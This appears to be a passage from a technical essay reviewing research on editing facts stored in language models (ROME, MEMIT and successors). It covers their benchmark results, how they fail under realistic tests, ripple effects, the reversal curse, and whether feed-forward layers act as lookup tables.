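Now suppose k₂ is very common in ordinary text, so C = I + 9k₂k₂ᵀ, where I is the identity, as if the sample contained nine extra copies of k₂. C⁻¹k* is now (0.676, −0.432). Its product with k* is 0.676 and its product with k₂ is 0.06, so the Space Needle still gets exactly (0, 2), while the second building's output moves by 0.06/0.676, or about 0.09, of the change.

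This protection makes the side effects on some other keys larger. The key (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to k₂, moves by 0.8 times the change with the first C and by about 1.18 times the change with the second. ROME pushes its side effects into directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so it protects common subjects better than obscure ones.

### Finding the key and the value

To get k*, ROME runs texts ending in "Space Needle" through the network and records the neurons' activations at the last token, "le", in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. Earlier words affect these activations somewhat, so the method puts short random texts before the name and averages the results. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score in the tests below fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

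There is no comparable way to read off v*. ROME has to search for it. It replaces the layer's output at "le" with a trial vector, keeps all the weights fixed, and measures the probability of "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then adjusts the trial vector to raise that probability, for up to 20 steps. The search minimizes

loss = −log P(Paris | prompt) + penalty

where the penalty grows if the model starts to continue "Space Needle is a" differently. Its purpose is to keep the subject a tower while its location changes. When the search ends, the formula writes the resulting vector into W.

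The search tries vectors until one makes the rest of the network output "Paris", and the update then makes the layer produce that vector. Nobody has decoded how the model represents "in Paris". Because the vector was chosen to produce the new answer, success on the original prompt is nearly guaranteed. Better tests are whether the edit also works on rewordings the search never used and whether answers about similar subjects stay the same.

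### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact for this purpose. It contains 21,919 false facts, such as that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about similar subjects. For Gazi University, these subjects include the Turkish Historical Society, which the edited model should still place in Ankara.

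An edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to the rewordings. The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true object remains more probable. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
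|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the new fact, made the edit hold across most rewordings but also changed the answer for many similar subjects. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move. This preserved the answers for similar subjects but made the edit depend on the wording. ROME avoided both problems, and its score on similar subjects (the neighborhood score) was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's.

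The criterion is lenient, because an edit passes even if the new object has a probability of 2% and the true one 1%. With ROME, though, the new object's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on the rewordings.

Fifteen volunteers also compared longer texts from the edited models, covering 50 inserted facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose the text from constrained fine-tuning. But they chose the fine-tuned text as more fluent 1.3 times as often as ROME's, a difference that the automatic measure of fluency had not detected. Some edits also led the model to describe the subject as a different kind of thing. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

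Meng and colleagues saw the edits as confirming their tracing results. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to rewordings at layer 18, near the peak they had found by tracing. They also tried fine-tuning the attention weights in layer 33. The resulting model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. They concluded that late attention affects which words come next and that the feed-forward layers recall the fact. But this test changed the editing method as well as the location, and constrained fine-tuning had also generalized poorly in a feed-forward layer.

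### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME was meant as a tool for studying storage, one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor for large numbers of facts, called MEMIT. It replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between new and old pairs:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C. A larger C₀ keeps old outputs closer to their original values, but leaves the outputs for the new keys further from the desired ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula would move the Space Needle's output from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), only halfway to the desired output.

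MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer 8 state at the subject's last token. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Editing one layer changes the keys in the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes them after each edit.

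After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 on rewordings and 73.7 on similar subjects, the last down from 83.5 before editing. It did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX. ROME had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits, and after 10,000 it scored about 50 on all three measures, no better than choosing between the two objects at random.

MEMIT's result depends partly on inserting all the facts in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the neighborhood score fell continuously, meaning that the edits increasingly damaged other facts. After enough edits with either ROME or MEMIT, the model abruptly lost its abilities.

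### Tracing and the best layer to edit

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where that fact is stored. Meng and colleagues had compared where facts are stored with where editing works best, but only using averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison separately for each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J.

They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

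rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

For example, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 gives 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They compared this with the share of the right answer's probability that returned when they restored clean feed-forward outputs around the same layer. If an edit replaces a stored fact, the two should rise together. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

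The team then tried to predict rewrite scores. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing result for the fact raised this to 94.8%.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer the team tried except the last. Most of the variance in the score presumably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the team got the same result when they measured success with rewordings and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a different dataset and a different way of locating facts.

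Perhaps inserting a false fact was simply the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems. In their example, GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, and the original problem is to make it answer "Sweden". The alternatives were:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name.
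- **Fact erasure:** lower the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact amplification:** raise the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact forcing:** make the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name.

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, the last on both one layer and five layers. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% across all the combinations. Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3%. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing, so tracing should have been most useful there. Even in that case, it was best to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

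Newer studies mostly agree. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location using three different wordings, which pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. These results suggest a region, but not a single layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was 0.33, because editing also worked well in many layers where tracing found little. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so the high value for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

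### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the original

Hase and colleagues suggested as an explanation that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute.

The network's structure makes this plausible. The residual stream at "le" is a sum that attention reads later. If layers 4 to 9 have added information pointing to Seattle, an edit elsewhere can add a vector that points to Paris more strongly. The search for v* finds such a vector with the original contributions still in place, so ROME doesn't have to find or remove them. The failure in GPT-J's last layer also fits this account. No attention comes after that layer, so a change at the subject's last token can't reach the position where the model answers, regardless of where the fact was.

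ROME's edits score 99% on average at the usual layer and above 96% at nearly all the others. An edit is about as likely to succeed at a layer where tracing did not locate the fact as at one where it did, so its success is not strong evidence of where the fact is stored.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem when they studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

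Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The selected heads now did as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did random ones. Of 24 single heads they chose at random, five were just as effective, though none had done well with the probes. The original difference between selected and random heads had come from using a poor edit. ROME also finds v* by searching, so its success is open to the same doubt, although Wang and Veitch didn't test individual facts or feed-forward layers.

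Part of the original claim still holds. The evidence that feed-forward layers enrich the subject's last token comes from blocking and restoring states, so it doesn't depend on ROME. Editing also works better on average at that token than at others. ROME showed that one feed-forward matrix can store a new association that the rest of the network uses under many wordings, which wasn't guaranteed. But being able to write "Paris" into layer 18 doesn't show that "Seattle" was stored there before.

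Causal tracing may also have been the wrong way to choose where to edit, and a better method might help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a subject's attributes from components that later extract the answer. It argues that causal tracing tends to select too many extraction components, and that edits to the lookup components are harder to undo. If so, knowing the mechanism is useful for editing after all, at least when the edit needs to last.

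GPT models may still recall facts by lookup, but this evidence weakens the idea that each fact is stored in its own separate place. That idea made it easy to think of the whole model as a table.

### Editing under realistic tests

By 2025, researchers had published many successors to ROME and MEMIT, most with scores close to 100%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that models had answered wrongly, using QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, the edited models answered correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. A corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT scored 55.2%. One form of plain fine-tuning did slightly better, at 61.1%.

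Most of the difference came from how earlier studies scored answers. Many used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and asks the model only for the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the evaluator still gives it "Wilhelm" before asking for the second word. The evaluator also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time in tests on 3,000 questions with the larger Llama-3-8b. The table shows ROME's percentage score, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

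| Test | Question alone | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, output cut to length, credit for matching tokens | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 95.4 | 78.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own hurt results the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it many times or contradicted it. One correctly stated that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of these errors are failures to stop rather than to store a fact, but they still matter to anyone using the model, and they show that an edit can disturb more than the fact it targets.

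Comparing probabilities, as CounterFact does, can hide failures too. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports results for MEND, an older method that trains a second network to produce the edits. After 1,000 edits, the new object was more probable than the old one in 51.5% of cases, but the model wrote the new object without also writing the old one in 1.8%.

According to *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), existing editing methods still often do well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model has to continue from its own words. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds a related problem in methods that insert the facts from a whole passage. During editing, the model can predict later facts partly from the sentences before them. Without those sentences, it recalls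 the facts poorly, especially those from late in the passage.

Repeated editing works even less well. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another to three models, after which ROME's success rate was 0.1% in each model and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. The edits also made the models fail nearly all unrelated questions. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, but no method exceeded 30% in the batch experiments. MEMIT's older score of 98.9 with 10,000 facts was much higher, which shows how much that score depended on a lenient measure.

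### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether edited models learn the whole fact or just connect a name with a word. One of their edits changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then gave the edited model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it shouldn't complete with "English".

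They tested nine methods in the ROME and MEMIT tradition, with 2,000 edits for each dataset. On CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B, MEMIT produced the new object for 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. They also reversed the experiment by inserting the statement that her language is *not* English. When prompted without "not", these edited models still produced the excluded object 81.5% of the time.

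ROME's design helps explain this, because the edit acts at the subject's last token, before "is" or "is not" appears. The edited layer therefore adds the same vector in both cases, and only the later layers can take the negation into account. The search for v* didn't require them to, since it rewarded the new object and never penalized it where it would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues call the success of model editing illusory, but their figures are more mixed. On another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT produced the new object for 77.5% of ordinary prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones, so the edited model did respond to the word "not". Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, as the early tests of BERT showed. Their other test, which asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false, is harder to dismiss. On CounterFact facts in Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's edits succeeded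 93.4% of the time when the model had to complete the sentence, but the model accepted the same statement as true only 37.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and new answers. They inserted 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three recent methods. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time.

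| Method | Teacher forcing | Exact answer without it | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit, which builds on the same approach as ROME and MEMIT, clearly changed the model's choice. The other two methods taught it to produce the new words but hardly affected which answer it picked. AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated facts the most, and the model's general abilities declined as the number of edits grew. These experiments, like those of Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, used open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest current models.

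This first round inserted the correct answers. Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the correct one. Overwriting a database field and then restoring it leaves the database unchanged. With AlphaEdit, however, the share of questions on which the model chose the intended answer fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.6% after the second, and was still only 56.8% after the third, which restored the correct answers.

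## Whether an edited fact has consequences

If a language model keeps a fact in one place, changing it there should also change the answers that depend on it. Thibodeau tested this in 2022, mostly on GPT-2 and partly on GPT-J, hoping that a successor to ROME might one day edit a model's internal search for plans.

### The tower in two cities

After a ROME edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model's output placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica, but only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When Thibodeau prompted the model about Rome instead, the output was about the Colosseum. When he prompted it about Paris, the output still placed the tower there. He reversed subject and object for many other edits and got the same result every time.

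Edits also mostly failed to carry over to prompts that described the subject instead of naming it. Thibodeau changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the model still answered French when he identified her by one of her films. He also changed Jeff Bezos's language to French. The model's answers reflected the edit when prompts named Bezos, but its answer for "founder of Amazon" wasn't quite what he had hoped for.

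He then edited the model to output that cheese comes from a cow's dung instead of its milk. The edit didn't change the answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it did change the answers for cheddar, feta and gouda. For "cheese", the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making it about 3,400 times less likely. Editing "cheddar" changed the answer for "cheese" even more than the answer for "cheddar". If the model were reasoning from cheese in general to its varieties, "fromage" should have changed too, and an edit to cheddar should have had little effect on cheese. Similarity between internal vectors explains the pattern better. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal space. Thibodeau warned, though, that his results varied a lot with the prompt.

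ROME's design explains some of this, because a prompt that never names the tower doesn't produce the key that triggers the edit. But there are two explanations for why the rest of the model's knowledge doesn't follow:

- **Separate entries:** the model stores the link from the tower to Paris and the link from Paris to the tower as separate one-way entries, and the edit replaced only the first. This would make the model look a good deal like a table.
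- **Override:** the edit adds a signal that outweighs the model's own knowledge without removing it, so the tower stays in Paris wherever the signal doesn't reach. The failures would then reveal more about ROME than about how the model uses facts it learned in training.

Both could be partly true, since an override can sit on top of one-way entries.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a larger test called RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took 2,000 recently changed facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects from the database Wikidata. For 54 relations, they wrote rules for what else should change after an edit. They counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table shows GPT-2 XL's percentage of correct answers on four of their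 six tests, illustrated by an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother. It also includes the older editing method MEND.

| What the test asks about | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically, such as the brother's own siblings | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
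| Facts that should stay the same, such as Prince's mother | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is hard to explain if the edit replaced only one entry. The model could name Prince's mother before the edit, and replacing his entry for siblings should not have changed that. But a strong signal at the end of his name could easily keep the model from recalling other facts about him.

The edits did carry over to aliases such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. Such aliases often contain the original name, which may be why the edits carried over to them much better than to "founder of Amazon". Accuracy on logical consequences was lowest for popular subjects, which have many more connected facts. With ROME in GPT-J, it was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for random ones.

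Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in a prompt that began "Imagine that". In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could often work out the consequences of a fact in its prompt, so its failures after an edit don't show that it couldn't reason about them.

Many of ROME's edits must have disturbed the model's knowledge rather than bypassing it. Where an edit simply missed a question, the model should have given its old answer, but the team examined 200 failures in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model said something like "unknown" or produced a wrong answer or unrelated text. These percentages somewhat understate how often edits missed, because the old answer counts as a success for facts that should stay the same.

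Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to the benchmark with newer models in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. In Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 96.3% on the edited facts and 53.8% on their logical consequences. The team also gave every method the related facts to edit, which should have made the test easier, so this isn't a clean repetition. In GPT-J, across five editing methods, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, and about 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

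### Questions that pass through an edited fact

If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with chains of two to four facts, each of which GPT-J could recall on its own before the edits. They changed one to four facts in a chain, asked about the end of the chain in three wordings, and counted at least one correct answer as a success. The table gives percentages for GPT-J.

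| Method | Recalls the edited facts | Answers directly | Writes out the steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original answers | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| New facts stored as text | – | – | 38.9 |

After ROME edits, the model could still recall every individual fact in 84.6% of the chains, so failed edits explain little of the drop from 40.5% to 7.4%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" new facts locally instead of integrating them.

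This looks like good evidence for an override. If the edit had replaced the fact that GPT-J normally uses, the new chains should have worked about as often as the old ones. But GPT-J may have answered some of the original questions by lookup, which it couldn't do for invented chains. The 40.5% may therefore overstate how well it combines its own facts.

Writing out the steps didn't help the unedited model, but it more than doubled ROME's score. A written chain puts each intermediate name into the text, where it can trigger the edit or the recall of the next fact. The last row of the table is for a system that doesn't change the weights. It stores the new facts in a searchable list and has the model check each step against that list. With this system, GPT-J scored about as well as it had with its original facts.

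*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters which layer is edited, using questions from the same benchmark. The researchers applied ROME to GPT-J and discouraged it from writing out intermediate steps. In some tests, they edited the first fact in a two-step question. For example, they changed the world's tallest building to the Eiffel Tower and asked which country the tallest building is in. In others, they edited the second fact, for example by changing the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain and asking the same question.

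| Edited layers | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 |

An edit to the second fact worked better in later layers, even though later edits generalized much worse to reworded prompts. This is probably because the network has to identify the Burj Khalifa before it can use a fact about it, and by then the computation has passed layer 5. Unlike a database entry, an edited fact therefore has consequences only if it is in a layer where the rest of the computation can use it.

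The 39.8% in the last row may reflect overuse of the inserted word rather than a need for several copies of a fact. When the team edited the second fact, the correct final answer was the inserted word itself, "Spain", so a model that output "Spain" too readily would do well on this test. The six copies also lowered the score for leaving similar subjects alone from 76.3 to 17.0, so the model was clearly overusing the inserted words. When the team edited the first fact, the correct answer was "France", not the inserted "Eiffel Tower", and six copies did slightly worse than one copy in layer 5.

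The team also found the original answer among the edited model's top ten candidates in 46% of cases and took this as evidence that the old fact had survived. The evidence is weak, because attention heads that raise the scores of all cities could put Paris in the top ten even if the model recalled nothing about the tower.

### Side effects of a strong signal

If an edit works by adding a strong signal, naming the subject should also affect unrelated answers. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found edits that did this and called them "loud facts". After they edited a small GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the museum led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and also raised the score of "Vatican".

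To measure the effect, they placed the edited statement before CounterFact's questions about similar subjects. For example, the model read that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then had to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's native language. The table gives the neighborhood scores, where a higher score means fewer side effects.

| | Usual test | After the edited statement |
|---|---|---|
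| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The unedited models also did worse after reading the false sentence, presumably because they tend to repeat recent words. But in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the drop more than twice as large. The usual test had missed this because its questions don't mention the edited subject.

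Tests like this need to compare the edited model with the unedited one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) checked 2,000 questions from ZsRE, another common dataset for measuring side effects. Only about 33% of the reference answers matched Llama 3 8B's answers before any edit, so a wrong answer after an edit often isn't caused by the edit.

### Recovering the old answer

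The two explanations also differ on what happens to the original fact. If the edit replaces the only copy, the fact should be gone, but an override leaves it in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover the original answers with a mask, a fixed pattern that sets some weights in an edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask for each model and method on 3,000 edits, then tested it on new ones. In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the weights made the model rank the original answer above the inserted one for 82% of new ROME edits, compared with 0.2% without the mask. For 77%, the model's top answer matched the one it had given before the edit. ROME's reversal rate was 79% in Llama 3.2 and 68% in Qwen 2.5, and MEMIT's rates in the three models were between 70% and 78%.

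The mask can't have supplied the original answers, because it was the same for every fact and wasn't trained on these ones. The answers must have survived in the remaining weights. This is the clearest evidence for an override, though it doesn't show where the old facts are stored. ROME adds its update to the existing weights, so the original association might still be in the same matrix and take effect again once the mask weakens the update.

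Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the inserted answer as it usually did to an original one. Attention in later layers then strongly favored the inserted answer, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before. The model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 and the inserted ones 0.866. Edited facts therefore differ substantially from facts the model learned in training, so their failure to spread is weak evidence about how learned facts behave.

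The team also argued that the masked weights are necessary for editing, because ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when they applied the mask during the edit. This argument is less convincing, because removing a tenth of a layer's weights might interfere with an edit for other reasons.

### Facts learned in one direction

Facts learned through training, rather than edited in, are a better test of whether models store ordinary facts as one-way entries. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. On the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. On the name-first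 facts, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. When it was given the description of a name-first fact, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so the model wasn't merely failing to express something it had partly learned.

More wordings, larger models and examples of other facts in both directions didn't help models reverse statements they had learned in training. Yet the models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, because that helps it predict B, but creates no pressure to change how it represents B.

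They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts appeared in which order in the training text, and the company may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

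The experiments with invented facts are the best support for separate entries. They also mean that Thibodeau's reversed prompts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because ordinary training on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower wouldn't have changed what the model said about Rome either. Berglund and colleagues called the earlier editing results "circumstantial evidence" because editing isn't how models normally learn, which is also why they ran their own test.

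One-way storage, however, depends at least partly on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

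### Facts that share a structure

Some facts have a structure that a model can learn. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in three different rings. Each fact gave an entity's neighbor up to four steps away in one direction. For some pairs of opposite relations, they included one direction in the training data only as part of longer chains. The model still answered at least 93.95% of questions about that direction correctly in each ring. Its internal vectors formed rings, so it had learned an arrangement from which it could derive facts, rather than a separate entry for each one.

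ROME often damaged this arrangement. The team measured the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after an edit and calculated

distortion = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

where D is the table of distances and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving an entity's neighbor by one step gave an average distortion of 1.80, but moving it by four steps gave 27.90. More distortion went with a larger loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). Even when the team used ROME to correct a mistake, the model's accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 points.

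Nishi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements, for example that the month eight months after January is August, July or June instead of September. The further the false month was from the right one, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

Separate entries are therefore a poor description of what the model has learned about the months. They are more plausible for arbitrary facts, such as who someone's mother is. CounterFact consists mostly of such facts, so tests that use it focus on the part of a model's knowledge most likely to resemble a table.

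## Whether a feed-forward layer is a memory in theory

Researchers use editing experiments to study how a trained model stores facts. Theorists have instead designed layers that provably store facts and calculated how many those layers can hold. Applying their results to GPT-2 first requires deciding what counts as a memory, because every feed-forward layer has the key-value form.

### Three neurons that compare two numbers

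Two neurons can calculate an absolute value, as described earlier. With a third, a layer can compare two numbers and return the larger one. If f is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, then

max(a, b) = f(a − b) + f(b) − f(−b)

The last two terms always sum to b. The first term adds a − b when a is larger and nothing otherwise. Viewed as a key-value memory, the layer has the keys (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the values 1, 1 and −1.

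| a | b | f(a − b) | f(b) | f(−b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | −7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | −2 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

A lookup table for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries and wouldn't cover 4.5 and 1. These three key-value pairs give the right answer for every pair of real numbers. Three neurons aren't deliberating, but any system that chooses between alternatives has to compare them somehow, and the key-value form allows comparison.

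Researchers still often infer a layer's function from the form of its equation. *Locas* (2026) describes feed-forward layers as "soft look-up table" memories based on the equation, while *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same equation for neurons that do arithmetic. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines an associative memory broadly as an operator that maps keys to values, where both can be anything. By that definition, every function is a memory, including the maximum function.

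There is even a theorem that seems to settle the matter. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, proved that a feed-forward layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of examples. Let φ(x) be the activations of the hidden neurons for the input x. Run F examples through the layer and record the outputs y₁ to y_F. For any new input z, the layer's output is then

output(z) = (1/F) Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z), with K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(z)

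C is the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples, which must vary enough for C to have an inverse. K measures how similar two inputs are, so the output is a mixture of recorded outputs, weighted by similarity.

The maximum layer meets the theorem's conditions with just three examples: (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each activates a different neuron with strength 1, and the formula reduces to the equation for max(a, b). The layer is right about every pair of numbers, but one could use the theorem to call it a memory of just three facts, that the larger of 1 and 0 is 1, the larger of 1 and 1 is 1, and the larger of −1 and −1 is −1. Garcia and colleagues sensibly use the theorem to design layers that store facts, but it holds whatever a layer does, so it can't show that a layer works by lookup.

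### How much room facts need

Unlike the maximum layer, a layer that works as a memory should need more weights as the number of facts grows and should not help with facts it hasn't stored.

The first requirement comes from information theory. If a fact has M equally likely answers, recording the right one takes log₂ M bits, so N unrelated facts take N log₂ M bits. For 1,000 facts with 1,024 possible answers each, that is 10,000 bits. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that no model can answer perfectly with fewer bits, up to rounding. The maximum layer needs only three neurons for any number of pairs because its answers follow a rule.

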